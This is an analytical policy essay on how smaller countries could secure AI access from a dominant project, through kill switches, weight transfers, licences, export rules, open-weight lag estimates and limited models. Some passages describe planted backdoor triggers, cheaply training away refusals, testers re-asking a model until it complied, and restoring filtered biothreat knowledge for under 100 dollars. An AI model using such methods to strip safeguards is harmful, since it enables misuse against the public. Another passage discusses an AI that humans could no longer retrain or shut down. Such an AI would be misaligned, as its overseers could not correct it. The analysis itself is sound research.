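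The June order shows how hard it would be to judge a breach. American officials saw it as an emergency safety measure, while some politicians abroad saw a "kill switch". If allies had held switches of their own and treated the order as a broken promise, they might have destroyed data centres over a problem that Anthropic fixed in 19 days. A switch that pauses machines is therefore much safer than one that destroys them, and a waiting period of a month or more would leave time to settle such a dispute. Both changes also weaken the threat, partly because the project could use the waiting period to prepare.

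### Whether the leverage will last

Every device that works by threatening the provider with a loss becomes weaker if the provider stops needing its partners. Suppose the project has 20 gigawatts when Ruritania signs its agreement. Ruritania's single gigawatt is 5% of the total, but it falls to 1% when the project reaches 100. If AI helped the project design its own chip-making machines, the Netherlands would lose its leverage as well. Forethought expects the United States to become powerful enough to dominate without allied support, and the country could then break its promises and lose little.

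Forethought argues that middle powers should use their leverage early, because it shrinks as the United States pulls ahead. Leicht also sees a cost to waiting. He estimated that a group of middle powers would need about 500 billion dollars over four years to build their own frontier model, and that a six-month delay would add at least 100 billion.

But an early bargain helps only if it still constrains the project later. If Ruritania uses its leverage to get another written assurance, the assurance will weaken along with the leverage. It would do better to get something that keeps working without the project's goodwill, such as a locally hosted model with a permanent key. Countries with strong bargaining positions could demand switches before supplying the next generation of chips. Acting early is also politically difficult, since voters may see little reason to risk a trade dispute over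 a service that still works.

Forethought proposes a last resort for when the leverage has gone. The United States would train its superintelligence to refuse to attack or subjugate other countries, and perhaps also to guarantee them equal access to frontier AI. To make this binding, the Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, and that Americans might think the idea insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify it, because they would need to know not only how the system was trained but also that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI protecting them.

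## Handing over model weights

If the project gave Ruritania unencrypted weights, Ruritania would not need a promise that the model would keep working, because it could run the model on its own chips without contacting the project. After a dispute, the project could close Ruritania's accounts and refuse to send anything more, but Ruritania's hospitals could keep using the model they already had.

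### What a copy includes and leaves out

The weights contain very little information about how the developers trained the model. Ruritania's engineers could not recover from them the full collection of training text, the rewards used in post-training or the experiments that failed. They could use the model indefinitely without knowing how to build its successor. Ruritania would also not receive the filters and monitoring programs that the project runs around its own models, unless the project chose to include them.

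Ruritania could change the model without the original data or training code, whereas Britain needed source code to change the software on its F-35s. Ruritania's engineers could collect several thousand medical conversations in their own language and continue training the model on them, which would shift the weights slightly. Adjusting every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training procedure stores extra numbers for each one. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

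A free copy of a model's weights is of little use to a country that lacks the resources to run the model well. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what an AI system would need to qualify as a "digital public good", a label that an international alliance gives to open software and data that serve development goals. No AI system had yet qualified. In a foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach because the data, computing power and expertise needed to run it well are concentrated elsewhere.

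### Public release, government transfer and licences

The project could publish the weights, give them to one government, or license them to named companies and universities. Published models usually carry a licence too, but the developer doesn't know who has downloaded them.

| | Public release | Transfer to one government | Licence to named users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | Anyone with enough chips | That state and whomever it lets in | The organisations that signed |
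| What the project can check | Almost nothing | Whatever inspections the state accepts | Whatever audits the contract allows |
| What it can do about a breach | Sue a user it can identify | Withhold the next version, or impose trade penalties | Sue, end the licence, withhold the next version |
| Whether it can recall the copy | No | Only if the state cooperates | Only if the user cooperates |

Licences for model weights vary in how much they restrict use. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence. That licence allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that new licences for some other Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

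Such terms work reasonably well against a company with an address, assets and a reputation, since a court can fine it or order it to stop. They work badly against a foreign government, which courts elsewhere can rarely compel, and not at all against a thief, who never agreed to them. The owner also has to discover the breach, and the committee points out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

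In Hart and Moore's terms, a project that licenses its weights keeps the legal right to exclude others from the model but gives up the physical means of doing so. Its best remaining sanction is to withhold the next version. This works only if the project has a better model that the recipient wants, and it would not stop a recipient that already has all it needs for a harmful purpose.

### What it costs to run a trillion-parameter model

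A parameter is, for this purpose, another word for a weight. Running a model requires enough chip memory to hold all of them at once, so the first step is

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often store each weight in two bytes during training. They can later compress it to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. The table assumes that each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, the amount on Nvidia's B300, and that a quarter of it is kept free for conversations in progress, which leaves 216 gigabytes for weights. It covers a model with one trillion weights and one with 1.6 trillion, the size of V4-Pro.

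| Bytes per weight | Memory for 1 trillion weights | Chips | Memory for 1.6 trillion weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 10 | 3,200 GB | 15 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 5 | 1,600 GB | 8 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 3 | 800 GB | 4 |

Nvidia's chips commonly come in servers of eight, so a single server could hold V4-Pro at one byte per weight. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts, the server draws 16 kilowatts. The data centre in the earlier compute-for-access example cost about 45 billion dollars per gigawatt for equipment and buildings, or 45,000 dollars per kilowatt. At that rate, the server and its share of a building would cost about 720,000 dollars, which a large hospital could afford.

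A national service needs many more servers because many people use it at once. Suppose 10 million Ruritanians each ask ten questions a day, and the average answer is 1,000 tokens long. Suppose also that demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, and that a server can produce 10,000 tokens a second across all its users.

- 100 million answers × 1,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens a day
- 100 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.16 million tokens a second on average
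- 1.16 million × 3 ≈ 3.5 million tokens a second in the busiest hour
- 3.5 million ÷ 10,000 = 350 servers, or 2,800 chips
- 2,800 × 2 kilowatts = 5.6 megawatts
- 5.6 megawatts × 45 million dollars ≈ 250 million dollars

If the equipment lasts five years, this comes to 50 million dollars a year. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about 5 million. Before salaries, the total is less than 2 dollars a year for each of Ruritania's thirty million people. Sending the same questions, each with 2,000 tokens of background, to GPT-5.6 Luna at OpenAI's June prices would cost about 290 million dollars a year. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in ability, but at this volume the chips would pay for themselves in less than a year.

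The prices developers charge to run their own models also suggest that open-weight models can be cheap to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could attack a simulated company network. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly 85 dollars with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated 1.19 dollars with the open-weight V4-Pro.

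The estimate for Ruritania depends most on the speed of the servers and the length of the answers. A reasoning model that used 10,000 tokens per answer would need ten times as many chips, or 28,000, costing about 2.5 billion dollars. AI agents that work for hours would need even more. For ordinary questions, though, money would be less of an obstacle than finding someone willing to sell Ruritania the chips and hiring engineers who could keep 350 servers running.

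### Do weights end dependence?

American companies are a test case, because many of them now use models from China, which their government distrusts. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into this practice. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that they also examined whether American buyers had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

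The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that Beijing wants lasting dependence on Chinese AI, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

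The companies gave investigators a less alarming account. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least 5,000 dollars to run. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

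Alibaba could not switch off Airbnb's copies. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but it would have to do so only if, for example, Congress banned the model or engineers found a serious fault in it. The chairmen also warned that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's six-month estimate doesn't support a figure that large, but it comes from one technically skilled company. A government with hundreds of offices might take much longer, particularly if it had bought software without knowing which model was inside.

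Having the weights also protects against disruptions smaller than a cutoff. AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. Users can host them privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and pay only for computing power. They can also rely on the model because the developer cannot change or retire it. Open weights also make collaboration easier, and some safety research is impossible without them.

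The chairmen's argument is stronger for future models. Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and the state funds and subsidised computing that help support them may not last. Some have already tightened their licences. A user that wants the next model still has to accept the developer's terms.

Suppose Ruritania has a copy of a model worth 10 a month to its hospitals, and the project has been sending a new version every six months, each worth an extra 1 a month. If the project then stops, Ruritania keeps its 10 a month and misses nothing for the first six months. It then misses 1 a month for the next six, and the shortfall grows by another 1 a month with each missed version, for a total of 6 in the first year and 36 over two years. In the earlier example, Ruritania lost 89 in one year when the project withdrew every metered model. The formula for the cost of a cutoff doesn't count the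 36 as a loss, because it includes only what Ruritania had on the day supply stopped.

This is the best argument for weights, but it applies better to hospitals than to banks, which need up-to-date models to defend themselves. Chips also wear out. If the project or its government controlled the supply of chips, Ruritania would have perhaps five years before it had too few working chips to run its copy of the weights.

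American companies can also change suppliers. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, so no single developer could deny the company an upgrade for long. Under a monopoly, Ruritania would depend on one project for new models and would have to judge whether that project was likely to keep publishing them.

### Hidden behaviour

A recipient may also worry that the model has hidden flaws. Someone could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input, and then to write insecure code or give slanted advice. The chairmen warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. Ruritania could have the same worry about an American project, which could also introduce a flaw by mistake without anyone noticing.

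The usual answer is that a recipient can run open weights on its own machines and alter them. Using a computer with no outside connection prevents spying, because it can't send anything abroad, but the model could still give bad advice or write flawed code that does damage inside Ruritania. Further training might remove a hidden trigger, but the engineers couldn't easily tell whether it had. Reading the weights doesn't settle the matter, because they are trillions of unlabelled numbers.

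Even so, a state with the weights can investigate a model far more thoroughly than one with only a user account. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one for dangers takes far fewer. Open weights therefore let more research institutes and governments check a model and reproduce its faults. The commentary's publisher has an interest in defending Chinese policy, but testing does take far fewer chips than training. Ruritania could not train V4-Pro, but it could run millions of test questions through it and share the results with other countries.

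### Copies that nobody can recall

A project that hands over its weights gives up most of its control over misuse, as well as its control over supply. Filters and account bans work only while the model runs on the project's own machines. The project can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before handing it over, but this behavior is stored in the weights, and anyone who has them can change it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing than the original training did. Training methods that leave out dangerous knowledge altogether are meant to solve this problem.

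AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but the testers only had to ask again a few times. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a powerful model by the Chinese developer Zhipu takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which a criminal group could easily afford.

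AISI concludes that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The risk of misuse is therefore irreversible if the model is dangerous. AISI also says that open-weight models bring real benefits, and that the difficulty is balancing these against the risks as the models improve.

Over several days in late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open weights in serious attacks, but not that the attacks would have failed without them, since the attacker might have used another model or written the tools by hand.

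Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified, so publishing it gave attackers something new. AISI's measurements suggest that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, which gives defenders a short time to prepare. A monopoly project that released its weights could close a much larger gap.

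Giving the weights to one government instead of everyone reduces the danger only as long as that government keeps them secure. At one byte per weight, V4-Pro is 1,600 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in about 21 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Limiting how much data can leave the building could slow the theft, but every government that received a copy would have to do this.

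Suppose each government has a 2% chance every year of having its copy stolen (the figure is invented). If the thefts are unrelated, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18% when ten states hold the weights and about 64% when fifty do. A project that gave the weights to every excluded state, so as to treat them equally, might therefore come close to publishing them without having decided to. It could reduce the risk by letting neighbouring states share one well-guarded site, but then Ruritania would again depend on whoever ran the site.

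### China's draft export rules

In October 2026 China's government proposed a legal distinction between using a model and possessing it. The commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Until the ministries adopt a final list, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it.

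The draft restricts a large model if it meets any one of several conditions, such as taking at least 10^26 calculations to train, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the ten most capable models in the world. It also restricts models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data", and bans exports of models trained on "core data".

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson explained the main test, which is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. For a restricted model, this test gives the following results.

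| What happens abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Customers use the model through an API, website, app or hosted software | Not an export of the model |
| A light version runs on a user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| The company installs the model on its own cloud machines | An export that can receive an automatic licence |
| The company installs the model locally for a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
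| The company publishes the model | An export that can receive an automatic licence |
| The model is already public | Outside the rules |

A Ruritanian ministry could therefore subscribe to a restricted Chinese model without anyone applying for a licence, but the developer would need one to install an unpublished model in the ministry's building. The United States, by contrast, treated remote use by foreigners as an export in June. China's approach is less restrictive for customers, but it keeps the models on machines that Chinese companies control, and it doesn't guarantee access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed with leading companies whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models.

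The ministry promises near-immediate approval for publication, while a private installation for one customer has to go through licensing. Publication can't be reversed, so a ministry that wanted only to stop dangerous capability from spreading would have made it the hardest thing to get approved. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and encourage open-source development. The House committee offers a less charitable explanation, pointing to an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The ministry could have both motives, since the draft also bans exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI.

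China's AI export controls have not yet stopped leading developers from publishing models. According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad (reported in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). But even if officials approve publication automatically this year, they will know what each company is about to release and could later start refusing approval.

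The exemption for public models reflects the fact that no export rule can retrieve a file that foreigners already have. V4-Pro is below the 2-trillion-parameter limit but ranks among the world's ten most capable models, so it would face restrictions if DeepSeek had not published the weights. A Ruritanian hospital that has downloaded V4-Pro can keep using it whatever the final list contains, but it has no assurance that it will be able to use DeepSeek's next model.

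## How far the best open-weight models trail the frontier

If the project closed Ruritania's accounts, the hospitals would probably fall back on the best model anyone can download. How much they lost would depend on the lag between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in an open-weight model.

A longer lag increases the loss from a cutoff in two ways. The downloadable model the hospitals fall back on is worse, which lowers *f*, and they wait longer for one as good as the model they lost, which raises *m*. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that the frontier model is worth 10 a month, each month of lag lowers the fallback's value by 0.5, and switching costs 5.

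| Lag in months | *f* | *m* | Cost of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | (10 − 8) × 4 + 5 = 13 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7 | (10 − 6.5) × 7 + 5 = 29.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | (10 − 5) × 10 + 5 = 55 |

A lag two and a half times as long makes the loss from a cutoff about four times as large. The formula overstates the loss somewhat, because better open-weight models would be released during the wait.

### Counting the months

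The simplest method uses only test scores and release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from when a closed model first scored at least as well to the open-weight model's release. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example, came out 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose score it matched. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 outscored every earlier open-weight model, and these 23 had lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months.

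This subtraction gives the age of an open-weight model's abilities. After a cutoff, Ruritania would instead need to know how long it must wait for an open-weight model to match the best closed model available on the day of the cutoff, which researchers can work out only afterwards. For Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, the wait was less than five months. On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. A customer who had permanently lost Fable 5 in the June shutdown would have had a replacement by then, at least as measured by test scores.

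Those scores come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind the frontier. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind at release. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since K3.1 Pro.

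The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December. A country that could not use Chinese models, or did not trust them, would have had a fallback about six months behind instead of three. Every country would be in the same position if China's government stopped its companies from publishing new models.

### General ability

Epoch AI measures general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap was about 7 ECI points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11).

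For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. Because the scores were uncertain (Kimi K2.6 had a best estimate of 151.6 but a plausible range from about 148 to 159), they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

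That rule favors open-weight models. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six. The increase from three months to four since October 2025 may mean little, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

The frontier has advanced considerably since May. In October, *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and in November it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on this index, as it does on Artificial Analysis's, it still trails Fable 5.2 by 8 points.

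Averages across many tests can hide larger gaps in particular skills. When Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Cyber skills

In July 2026 AISI published results from 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while eight would normally need an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

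AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the frontier of cyber skills. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may stall from poor planning over a long task rather than a lack of hacking skill. From the two kinds of test together, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

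The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task versus $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 versus $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Ruritania could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help when its engineers can check which one worked, but not when the model can't solve the task.

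AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but independent testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October, matching the closed frontier's score from 6 to 7 months earlier.

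An open-weight model can thus have the same kind of ability as a frontier model but be noticeably worse at it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber skills when it was released, but well below the strongest closed American models.

### Why the real gap is probably larger

A 2026 comparison measured, for each of 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

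Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models do more to raise their scores on public tests. Part of the difference may come from how the tests are run. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. But a hospital's work resembles a private test, since no developer has trained on its records. Ruritania would be wise to plan for a lag closer to 8 or 10 months than to 3 or 4.

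Public comparisons also miss any lead that laboratories hold in unreleased models. Raschka measures the lag from when the public can first use a closed model, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview in April, two months before the company released Fable 5 to the public. A monopoly project could keep its best models entirely to itself, leaving outsiders unable to measure the lag.

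Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It finds that in each era open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model. These findings could both be right, because open-weight developers may match the first model of an era sooner than they used to while closed developers move further ahead in the meantime. If so, Ruritania would get a useful fallback sooner but still lose more in a cutoff.

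### Converting months into ability

A lag of four months means little without knowing how much models improve in four months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If open-weight models trail on these tasks by the same number of months as on other tests, then

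ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Open-weight horizon if the frontier is at 27 hours | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours | 2 |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 3.9 hours | 2.7 |

The last column uses an older rate. METR (2026) noted in January that, in its original data, the length of tasks models could manage doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a model seven months behind the frontier could manage tasks half as long as the frontier model could, compared with only about a quarter as long at the November rate. Open-weight developers could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability.

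The ratios are rough, because a horizon twice as long doesn't make a model twice as useful, and equal ratios may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That problem is smaller for today's best models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes.

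Human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because few people have time to do the tasks as a comparison. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The ratios in the table are therefore more reliable than the hours. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the ratio for a seven-month lag between about 3.4 and 4.5.

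AI may also improve more slowly at everyday work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. If the same is true in hospitals and tax offices, being seven months behind would disadvantage them less than the table suggests.

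### When a few months matter

Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The size of this premium and the speed of frontier progress define four scenarios for middle powers. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies use vast computing power to build systems that others cannot easily copy. These companies also guard their research and learn to prevent distillation. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access. The other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

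The two variables are partly linked, as Winter-Levy acknowledges, because heavy spending on computing power may both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The table of time horizons shows another link, since faster progress increases the premium even when the lag in months stays the same.

If the premium is small, Ruritania can rely on downloadable models and concentrate on getting its hospitals and firms to use them well. If the premium is large but progress is slow, Ruritania has time to negotiate for access or find other suppliers. If the premium is large and progress is fast, it has little time to do either.

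For most civilian purposes, a country that is six months behind gets the same benefits six months later. The lag can matter more in a contest, where the outcome depends on what the opponent has. Leicht argues in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* that trade can protect middle powers while AI remains mainly civilian, but that they may eventually need near-frontier models to defend against AI-powered aggression.

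In cybersecurity, a Ruritanian bank with access to frontier models can already look for its own flaws before criminals have equally good tools. AISI describes the lag between frontier and open-weight models as "preparation time". If the bank loses access and has to use the best open-weight model, it has no head start over criminals, who can download the same model, and it is behind any hostile state with a frontier model.

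### Whether the fallback would survive a monopoly

All these measurements come from a world in which many companies train models. If a monopoly project banned training elsewhere, the best open-weight model would stop improving, and the lag would grow by a month every month, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Suppose the ban had begun on 3 December 2026, with the best open-weight model three months behind and the frontier's time horizon 1.8 times as long. If the project kept up the current pace, the frontier's time horizon would be about 18 times as long after a year. If the end of competition slowed progress to one doubling of the time horizon every seven months, it would still be about 6 times as long.

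A ban would not need to be very strict to have this effect. Epoch estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 calculations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 outside the international laboratory they proposed, so both models would have been illegal. Outsiders could still have built small models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about half that limit to train.

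If the project were the only frontier developer merely because nobody else could keep up, others could keep training models, and the fallback might survive. Catching up can take much less computation than leading. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with perhaps a tenth of the training computation, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers identify a leader's main advances, reverse-engineer them and sometimes distil its models, so no advance stays secret for long.

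But followers would have no answers from the project's model to train on if it sold only finished goods, and few ideas to copy if it published no research. They would also need chips, which the project's government might control.

China's position would strongly affect whether a monopoly project could remove the open-weight fallback. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek are all Chinese, so an American project would need either China's agreement or a very effective blockade on chips. A joint American and Chinese project could do it much more easily, because the two governments could stop nearly all the developers that now produce strong open-weight models.

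Removing the fallback would also have a safety benefit. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed that a model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Under a ban, criminals would have only old models, and defenders with access to the project would have much more time to prepare. Ruritania would benefit only while the project kept serving it.

The project could offer a substitute by publishing the weights of each model after a fixed delay, say twelve months. Ruritania would then know how old its fallback would be, and could keep every model already published. But the project would decide whether to publish the next one, and would have good reason to refuse if a year-old model could still do serious harm.

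## Sharing narrow or deliberately limited models

A project that thought a year-old frontier model too dangerous to give away might still give Ruritania a weaker or safer one. If the model lacked dangerous abilities and never gained them, Ruritania could run it on its own chips indefinitely, and other countries would have little to fear. The safety of this arrangement depends largely on how the developer limits the model, because some limits no longer work once the recipient has the weights.

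| Limit | What the developer does | What happens once the recipient holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Built for one task | Trains the model only on, say, X-rays or protein sequences | The limit mostly lasts, because the model never learned anything else |
| Trained on filtered data | Removes dangerous material before training | The limit lasts until someone trains the model on the missing material |
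| Guarded | Trains the model to refuse some requests and runs filters around it | The recipient can leave out the filters and train away the refusals |
| Made smaller | Uses fewer weights or less training | The limit lasts, but newer small models may match older large ones |
| Released late | Waits months or years before sharing | Nothing in the weights limits the model, so the protection ends on the day of release |

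A narrow model can still be dangerous if its one task is dangerous. For example, a protein model might help someone alter a virus.

Developers often limit both what a model can do and who can use it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 only predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, and the company released it in stages. In May 2024 it published a scientific paper and opened a website where researchers could run a limited number of predictions for non-commercial purposes. Many scientists objected that they could not check or build on the work without the code. Six months later the company published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. A Ruritanian university would thus have moved from metered access to holding a copy, while a drug company there would have had neither. By then other teams had begun to publish similar models, and a monopoly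 project could have prevented them from doing so.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. They tested the models on harmless knowledge that can serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they discarded questions that models could guess and added a version of the test that hid the answer options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did as well as the ordinary models on unrelated subjects.

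The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. Safeguards added after pre-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps.

That resistance may be cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack would take about ten hours on an advanced chip and cost roughly 50 dollars, if the attacker already had suitable text.

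Maiwald and colleagues also trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. The widest filter removed about 5% of the data. Between the smallest and largest models, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it. For other proteins the figure was 99%, so the filter separated the two abilities well. Further training on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

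The cost of undoing the filter rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a protein model a hundred times as large would cost about 8,000 dollars, which many criminal groups could afford. But these tests measured skill at prediction, and nobody yet knows how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

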